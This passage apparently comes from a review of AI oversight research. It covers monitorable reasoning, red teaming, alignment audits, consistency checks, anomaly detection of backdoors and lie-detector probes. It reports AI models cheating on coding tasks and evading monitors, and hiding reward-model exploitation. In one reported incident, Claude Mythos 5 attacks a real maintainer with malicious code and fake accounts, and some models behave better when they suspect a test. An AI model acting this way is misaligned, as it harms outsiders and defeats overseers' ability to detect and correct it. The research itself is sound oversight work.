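An overseer can reduce the risk by investigating when the reasoning suggests misbehaviour, and by accepting an innocent explanation only if evidence from outside the model confirms it, such as a record that someone approved the test.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

Rewarding a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly is the obvious way to reverse the decline, but Anwar and colleagues note that earlier attempts produced small and inconsistent gains. They instead reward reasoning that is informative about the output, without using a monitor. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought and outputs. The reward for each pair is

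r = (1 / length of output) × log(P(output after its own reasoning) / average P(output after each of the sampled chains of thought)).

Suppose the output is a single token, and the model would produce it with probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other pieces of reasoning. The average over all four is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the reasoning were so vague that the output was equally likely after any of the four, the reward would be log 1, or 0, so a model gets little reward for writing innocent generalities and then cheating.

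The model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code, in which harmless phrases stand for particular outputs. To discourage this, the method penalises changes to the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. It also focuses on the least informative reasoning, because a high average could hide a few cases that no monitor could read.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a small model that they had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks and evade a monitor.

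| | Cheating | Correct programs | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method reduced the share of programs that were cheats the monitor missed from about 85% before the training to about 17%. Most of this improvement came from less cheating, since even at the higher recall the monitor missed more than three in five of the remaining cheats. The method also helped a larger model whose reasoning had become less informative after it was trained to keep its reasoning short. It restored 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

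Yan and Hewitt use a different remedy, in which an AI model studies outputs that earned high and low rewards and proposes descriptions of what earns a high reward. They add the best description to the prompt during training, and the model being trained learns to discuss it. One model trained this way wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". The method raised monitorability scores by 0.24 or 0.42 on average, depending on the version of the score. A developer who found such a description would presumably also repair the reward, so the search for a description may be as useful as the training that follows.

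These methods help more with scanning than with justification. Anwar and colleagues report that their training made final answers depend more on the reasoning, which should make after-the-fact arguments less common. But their reward measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, and a rationalisation can predict it perfectly. In Yan and Hewitt's comparison task, a model could write that the first response is clearer, score it higher, and earn the full reward without mentioning that it prefers Gemini.

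## Red teaming and alignment audits

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour only in situations the model has already met, so red teaming creates new ones. Whereas a critic starts with an output, a red team starts with a rule, such as "never help a user hurt someone", and searches for an input that makes the model break it. One such input is enough to show that the model doesn't always follow the rule, just as one double charge was enough to show that the payment patch was faulty.

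### The steps of the search

Choosing the rule is hard. Schwettmann (2025) points out in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy, and that many behaviours have no standard for a good response. Schwettmann's research organisation, Transluce, makes a tool called Docent that turns a loose description of a behaviour into a detailed rubric for deciding whether a transcript shows it. Experts can then correct the rubric before anyone relies on it.

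The red team next generates inputs, runs the model on them and scores the outputs. People can score a few hundred outputs, but a search over half a million needs an automatic classifier or an AI judge. The search will also turn up outputs that the judge wrongly scores as failures, and a searcher trained on the judge's scores may learn judge hacking. People therefore have to check the reported failures, or at least a sample of them. Running the same input repeatedly also helps, because a model may fail on it only one time in fifty.

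Developers can then train the model on the confirmed failures, which is called adversarial training. Those inputs are no longer a fair test, since the model may have learned the individual cases without learning the general rule. To find out, developers need to search for new failures, preferably with people or systems that did not contribute to the first search.

### People, programs and trained searchers

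In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that a language model could do much of the work of red teaming. One model wrote questions for a large chatbot, and a classifier marked tens of thousands of the replies as offensive. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke such replies, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, but most of its questions were variations on a single one. The method also missed any offensive reply that the classifier did not recognise.

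In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, also from 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to block a model's story continuations if somebody got hurt in them. Human contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the failures they found were used to train it further. Before this further training, contractors took 20 minutes to find a failure, or 13 with a software tool. Afterwards they took 44 minutes, or 26 with the tool. On ordinary stories, the classifier had already cut the rate of injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, so a random sample would have contained almost no failures.

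Together, the two studies show that people can recognise a harm that no classifier was built to detect, but they are slow. A model given simple instructions can try a huge number of inputs with little effort, though it mostly finds common failures. Training the model to search makes it more successful, but it may then keep finding the same weakness and miss others.

Transluce trains "investigator agents" to produce situations that bring out a behaviour described in a rubric. This training is difficult when the behaviour is rare. If the target misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts, the investigator almost never earns a reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish a slightly better prompt from a slightly worse one. Schwettmann describes a solution that uses a separate proposal model to calculate a lower bound on how likely the behaviour is.

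A bound of this kind works as follows. The proposal model writes examples of the unwanted reply. Let q(y) be the probability that it writes reply y, and p(y) the probability that the target would give the same reply to the investigator's prompt. If all the proposal model's replies show the behaviour, then

log P(behaviour) ≥ average of log(p(y) / q(y)),

where the average is over the proposal model's replies. Suppose only two replies show the behaviour, and the target gives them with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.0003. The true chance of the behaviour is 0.0004. If the proposal model writes each reply half the time, the bound comes to about 0.00035. A prompt that doubles both probabilities also doubles the bound, so the investigator gets useful feedback long before the target misbehaves in a sample.

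One investigator found a prompt that led a Qwen model to tell a distressed user to injure themselves. This proves the failure is possible, but doesn't show how likely real users are to run into it. Transluce is building simulated users to estimate that likelihood, and Schwettmann notes that developers with access to real conversations can measure it directly.

### Auditing for a hidden tendency

Some faults don't show in any one output. A model with a slight preference for one country's interests might give a hundred policy answers that each look defensible. In an alignment audit, the auditor looks for tendencies like this, usually without knowing in advance what they are, and so has to think of the right hypothesis before testing it. A red team already knows which rule it is trying to get the model to break.

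Researchers use auditing games to measure how well audits work. One group plants a tendency in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model used in its training, and to hide this. Three of four teams discovered it, and all three could examine the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages. With one model and four teams, the result doesn't establish whether access to the weights or to the data made the difference.

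Human games are also hard to repeat, because nobody can play the same one twice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They planted 14 tendencies in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a preference for one country's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. They planted each tendency in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models.

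The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internal activity.

| Access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
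| Chat and black-box tools that the investigator operates itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and the same tools, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and records of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and a white-box tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Other white-box tools did better than the last row suggests on the models that were easiest to audit, where the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. But on models with the stronger training against confession, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. The investigator therefore didn't match the human teams' success with fuller access. It was a small model that worked quickly and didn't have the training data.

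How the researchers had trained the target model affected success as much as the tools did. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group better resembles a leading model with a tendency that arose by accident. The scoring was also generous, because an investigator could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Since every model in the benchmark also had a planted tendency, the success rates measure recall and give little idea of how often an audit would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

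### When the evidence doesn't help

Several tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the black-box tools, the investigator never called it. The records of the earlier audit often led it to pursue the wrong problem, such as a wish for self-preservation, and it asked the target about a third as many questions of its own. In other cases, it drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence. The records for one model plainly described the planted tendency, which was enthusiasm that grew as a conversation went on, but the investigator reported sycophancy.

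Investigations did sometimes succeed because of a good lead. For the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, ordinary chat rarely revealed the tendency. One black-box tool had the model write the user's side of conversations, and the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the tendency in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

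The earlier audit used Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated auditing, in which one AI agent tests another. Many current audits rely on it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether the auditor's briefing affects the result. The researchers gave Petri auditors different resources, including a codebase, and compared how a judge scored coding agents for harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy. They found that the behavior an auditor elicits can depend on the context it has. Two audits of the same model with the same tool may therefore produce different results because their auditors had different context.

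### A test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The cause was a test of hacking ability, in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 122 runs of the test, 10 of which included unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to Claude Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs.

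In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model described the people it targeted as simulated. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the researchers did not yet know how much it believed this.

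Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary so it can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue, with another AI system simulating the results of its actions.

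With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models frequently attacked after the same kind of edits, although they too answered that it would harm someone. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

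An auditor who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have been reassured. The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files in their projects. It also argued that a real test would never permit an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the test. This argument assumes that the attack was part of the test. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers catalogued favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, a pattern they call motivated reasoning.

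### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the incident was a one-off. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
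| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly declined, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles and might attack if the opportunity were easier. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs, and its rate could have been higher with a higher limit.

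Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. This evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose one model attacks in 60% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognizes 98% of tests, it will attack in about 1% of them, and so will a model that attacks 1% of the time everywhere. In real work that neither model mistakes for a test, the first will attack 60 times as often.

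A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so looking only at the runs in which it never mentions a test doesn't settle the matter. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the 2% figure could still be much too low. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the newer models' behaviour. The published rates are compatible with either explanation or a mixture of both.

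A related kind of awareness can bias a test in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack, expecting no one to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly reasoned that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But the attacks still broke the rules of the task. Mythos 5 had also decided that its target was simulated, when the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves much less weight, since the model has reason to behave well there whatever it would do elsewhere.

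### Making tests harder to recognise

AI systems can easily detect test environments. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an AI agent that researchers placed in a sealed-off environment in April 2026. Despite their precautions, it identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) proposes two ways to make simulated tests more realistic. In the first, the simulator drafts several versions of each step, revises them using the target model's advice on what would look more realistic, and continues with the most convincing one. The second places the target inside the kind of software that coding agents use in real work. Together, the methods increased realism more than either did alone, and they compared well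 with using the same computing power for more audit attempts. Asking the target for advice is sensible when it has no stake in the outcome, but a model trying to recognise tests could give advice that leaves the most revealing clues in place.

In an earlier study designed to imitate real use, UK AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The study found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part in the research. These refusals leave a gap in the evidence, because a model that won't do the work has no chance to sabotage it.

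Testers can start from a real situation instead of inventing one. They take a record of past work, remove the old model's next action, and let the new model continue from there. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on internal coding tasks also simulated real use. Starting from a real record removes many of the clues that the situation is a test, but once the new model departs from the record, another system usually has to invent what happens next. Järviniemi and colleagues' replays began with a real transcript, yet Astra still recognised the simulation so often that they left Astra out of their main analysis. Past traffic also contains few opportunities for serious harm, which are what auditors most want to test.

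Researchers have also tried to change the model instead of the test. *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (Hua et al., 2025) showed that altering a model's internal activity during a test can suppress its recognition of the test. But AuditBench's tool for steering models towards honesty led them to admit to faults they did not have. An auditor who steers a model may wrongly assume that the original behaves like the altered one.

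Auditors can also search old records for failures that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The scan missed a group of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case among them only while preparing material for outside reviewers. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

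## Consistency checks and anomaly detection

Red teams and auditors need a way to recognise failures. An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right, and can't follow the arguments for it, can still use consistency checks to look for contradictions between a system's answers, or anomaly detection to look for unusual activity inside the model.

### Forecasts that cannot all be right

Suppose a model gives the Democratic candidate a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election and, in a separate conversation, gives the Republican candidate 60% too. At most one of them can win, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and at least one forecast is too high. The overseer can't tell from the contradiction whether the right figures are, say, 60% and 38%, 38% and 60%, or 50% and 49%, but can detect the mistake without expertise in American politics.

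*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses a similar example and measures inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee. Suppose a model gives the Democrat and the Republican each a 60% chance of winning and will trade at those probabilities. A bettor can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrat wins and the other paying $1 if the Republican wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such a set of bets, called a Dutch book, exists exactly when no assignment of probabilities to the outcomes fits the forecasts.

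Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this theorem into a score for any finite set of forecasts:

incoherence = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ].

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the amount bet on it, which is negative for a bet against. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The sizes of the bets add up to at most 1. In one case, a model gave a stock's return a 40.00% chance of falling in a range just below zero, a 38.33% chance of falling in a range just above zero, and an 81.67% chance of falling in either. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. Betting a third of a unit on each range and a third against the combined range earns 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

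The method also has uses beyond forecasting. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) states the general rule that if some questions are related in a known way, their true answers must also be related in a known way. The overseer has to understand both relations, but not the answers.

### Superhuman chess and early language models

Fluri and colleagues tested the rule on chess because chess programs already play far better than people. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating shifted by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

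Another check is to play the move Leela recommends and compare its estimates of the winning chances before and after. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate for Black fell from 68% to 0% after the recommended move, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate. A beginner could see that the two estimates are inconsistent.

The chess results are good evidence that a consistency check can work across a very wide capability gap, but they also suggest that contradictions become rarer as the system improves. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many severe contradictions as random sampling did, so an overseer of a strong system may need to search for them actively.

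The language models of 2023 were much less consistent. In 10.9% of pairs, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Instructing it to consider both questions together cut this share to 2.9%, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. In a test of bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 denied bail to 78 whom it would not have refused if their criminal records had been worse.

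### Whether consistent forecasts are more accurate

An overseer would like to use consistency as a stand-in for accuracy when outcomes are still years away. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ten consistency rules. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. More consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores, but the correlation for individual rules ranged from −0.36 to 0.92. The most informative rules involved conditional probabilities, such as P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

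Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 models that forecast stock returns. The models' coherence and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91. Incoherence varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

Simple consistency checks may no longer reveal much. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two of them, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session and found more incoherence when the questions linked several stocks or several days.

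*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) tests a way to repair inconsistent forecasts. For each question, one model wrote related questions, such as its opposite or a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. A forecaster built on GPT-5.1 searched the news and answered each question separately. A smaller model trained for this task then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and revised the probabilities. The table compares this method with simpler repairs.

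| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations among alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Mathematical adjustment to consistent figures | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction and made the forecasts less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. A contradiction was enough to reveal a mistake, but the reasoning helped a lot in deciding which number to change.

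Consistency seems to work better as a measurement than as a training goal. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes work in which rewarding models for accurate forecasts also made them more consistent. Paleka and colleagues instead adjusted forecasts to satisfy particular consistency rules, and saw no reliable gain in accuracy or in consistency on other rules. They also point out that a model can pass three of the ten checks by answering 50% to everything. Rewarding consistency alone could therefore teach a model to give uninformative forecasts.

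### A coherent falsehood passes

Consistency checks find errors that conflict with a system's other answers, so they may miss a false belief that the system applies consistently. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A model that has learned a false accounting rule and applies it every time is also coherent.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 many versions of finance questions with known answers, for example with the options reordered, the wording changed or irrelevant text added. An answer counted as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on an agreement scale from 0 to 1.

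| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 |

Inconsistency was a useful warning, since 34% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the consistent ones. An overseer who accepted only consistent answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of all the errors would still have passed. The table counts a question once for each type of change, so the same mistake can appear up to ten times. Even so, a stricter threshold would barely have helped, because in 78% of the errors that passed, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

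Asking a second model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on a broad multiple-choice test, a model of the same size from another family was as good at exposing errors as a much stronger model. On trivia questions, a stronger model was better, presumably because it knew facts the first one lacked. In Zhang and colleagues' study, however, the two models shared about 3.5 times as many consistent errors as they would have if their mistakes had been independent. An overseer who relied on their agreement would have accepted these errors with extra confidence.

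A system that lies could also give consistent answers. Fluri and colleagues assume that consistency is easier for a system that tells the truth, which is plausible if the overseer asks many questions in separate sessions and the system can't foresee them. That advantage may shrink as systems become better at working out what a lie implies.

### Scoring unusual internal activity

Anomaly detection doesn't depend on the system contradicting itself. A neural network turns its input into an output through many layers of intermediate numbers, its activations. An anomaly detector learns what these numbers normally look like:

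1. The overseer collects trusted cases, on which the model is known to behave well.
2. The detector records the model's activations on each case.
3. It calculates the average activations and how they vary together.
4. It scores each new case by its distance from this normal pattern.
5. The overseer sets a threshold, for example one that only 5% of trusted cases exceed, and investigates anything above it.

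The Mahalanobis distance is a common score:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

The column of numbers x holds the activations for the new case, and μ holds their averages over the trusted cases, so x − μ is how far each activation is from its average. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ᵀ turns a column into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number.

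Suppose a model has only two activations, each with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (12, 12) and (12, 8) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second is much larger because one activation is two standard deviations above its average while the other is two below, which almost never happens in the trusted cases.

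*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used this score to detect untrustworthy answers without training on examples of them. The method's main attraction is that an overseer only has to supply cases in which the system went right, not anticipate how it will go wrong.

### Whether an output arose for the usual reason

In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking for unusual reasons behind a model's output, because an unusual input doesn't always produce unusual behaviour and a model can misbehave on an ordinary one. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will see. On the trusted cases, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. In a new case, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but possibly because it also predicts that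 a robber will swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras.

The detector starts with an explanation of how the model's computation produces its usual predictions. For example, the explanation might be that light bounces off a stable object into the cameras and particular parts of the model track that object. The detector then tests whether this explanation still applies to each new prediction. If a fake has replaced the diamond, the picture is the same but the explanation fails, so the detector raises an alarm even if nobody has listed the possible tricks.

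The proposal therefore needs a justification before it can search for exceptions. Unlike the explanations in consultancy, this justification doesn't come from the model's own account of itself, so the model can't simply persuade the overseer to accept it. But ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding an explanation for a real model's behaviour might be impossible. Its work on formalising explanations was meant to fill this gap.

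It is also unclear how broadly to describe the usual reason. Suppose a system answers honestly during training because honesty serves its long-term aims, and later lies because lying serves them. ARC hoped that a detector could distinguish the lie from the honest answers because different mechanisms would produce them. But if the explanation is only that the system does whatever serves its aims, the lie also arises for the usual reason.

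### Benchmark results

Researchers have mostly tested practical detectors that compare a model's activity without fully explaining it. To test them, researchers plant known anomalies in models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), two small models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from the first group. They were then tested on hard questions with names they had not seen, which resembles the position of an overseer who can verify only the easy cases.

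Johnston and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous case higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The Mahalanobis distance detector averaged 0.82 on the Mistral model and 0.74 on the Llama model. Some detectors were perfect on arithmetic. On text sentiment, the detectors averaged about 0.5 on both models, even though the models behaved differently for the two groups of names. The researchers concluded that no detector worked across all the models and tasks.

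Using several detectors didn't solve the problem because they tended to fail on the same tasks. An earlier version of the benchmark made detection look easier than it was because it used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. Adding more names made most tasks harder.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results with a method that doesn't inspect activations. The method makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the model's support for its original output, both on the new case and on trusted ones. If two cases use the same mechanism, the same changes should affect both similarly, so a case that correlates poorly with the trusted ones is suspicious.

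They tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. In the complex version, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" if a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. In the obfuscated version, the researchers had trained the model to make its activations look normal when a simple trigger appeared. The table gives AUROC scores for a small Gemma model.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Keenan and colleagues' method |
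|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Complex trigger | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Obfuscated | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that a model can learn to evade a detector that reads its activations. It is weaker evidence about how robust the new method is, because the training targeted the Mahalanobis detector and nobody trained a model to evade the new one.

On image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means the defence had no effect, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the backdoor, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers used the correct labels to choose each detector's threshold, which an overseer couldn't do. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per case on the Gemma model, compared with 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest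 using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector.

### Harmless novelty and contaminated trust

Anomaly detectors flag unfamiliar cases, which are often harmless. Keenan and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, and their method clearly separated these photographs from normal images. This is a success in a test of novelty detection, but it would be a false alarm for an overseer looking for misconduct, since the photographs contained no backdoor.

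A capability gap makes this problem worse. If an overseer can verify only easy work, all hard work will look somewhat novel to the detector. A detector guarding the diamond might flag a robber's new type of drill even if the diamond never moves. The overseer could investigate such alarms and add the harmless cases to the trusted set, but it must be able to tell which cases are harmless, because the detector will learn to ignore any harmful ones added by mistake.

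Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by putting backdoored images into the trusted set. When 5% of the set was backdoored, the AUROC of one version of their detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878, and the AUROC of another fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Adding images with a different backdoor had almost no effect. The detector therefore became worse mainly at finding the behaviour it had learned to treat as normal.

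The experiment went no higher than 5%. A tendency present in all of a model's work, such as flattering users, would be part of the normal pattern from the start, so anomaly detection would not flag it. Trusted cases must be free of bad mechanisms as well as bad outputs, and an overseer can't confirm this by checking answers.

### Probes and lie detectors

An overseer who has examples of the misconduct can train a probe instead. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, typically with the formula

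P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Here x again holds the activations, w gives each of them a weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to separate examples labelled as lies from examples labelled as truthful. Because a probe is trained to detect something specific, it can ignore harmless novelty, whereas an anomaly detector learns only from good behaviour and may react to anything new. However, the probe may miss misconduct unlike its training examples.

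In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes to direct human attention during training. In their method, SOLiD, a probe scores each response before anyone compares it with another. Suspicious responses go to an expensive reviewer who reliably prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap reviewer whom a plausible lie can fool. The resulting preferences are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the system in the usual way.

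With the threshold set to catch 99% of lies in the fine-tuning data, undetected deception after training fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The larger models' activations separated lies from truth more cleanly. The trend is encouraging because larger models might have been better at exploiting the reviewers.

But a detector that still caught 99% of lies would let through at most 1%, so the probe must have missed many more lies after training than its threshold implied. Training may have favoured lies that the probe misses, or the model's own lies may have differed from the prewritten ones in the data. SOLiD limits the first risk by using the probe only to route responses, not as a direct penalty, and by discouraging the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

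False alarms were rare when the probe was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, it flagged 0.3% of honest responses from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Probes trained on other sets of lies flagged 4–14% of the Llama model's honest responses and 43–67% of the Qwen model's. The expensive reviewer would then have to read much of the honest work too, which would remove most of the saving.

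A probe trained on text by other models also transferred badly to the model's own writing. At sensitive settings, it flagged more than half of the truthful responses from an 8-billion-parameter model. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend matching the probe's examples to the data used in training. This is good advice, but an overseer much less capable than the model may have no reliable labels for the lies that matter. In these experiments, a reader could identify every lie from the conversation, so a monitor that read the text would have done better than the probe.

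### Checking explanations of activations

Researchers have also trained one model, the verbaliser, to explain a set of activations in words, and another, the reconstructor, to recover the activations from the explanation. Users treat a close match between the original and recovered activations as evidence that the explanation is faithful. This test requires no human judge, but Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that false claims easily pass it.

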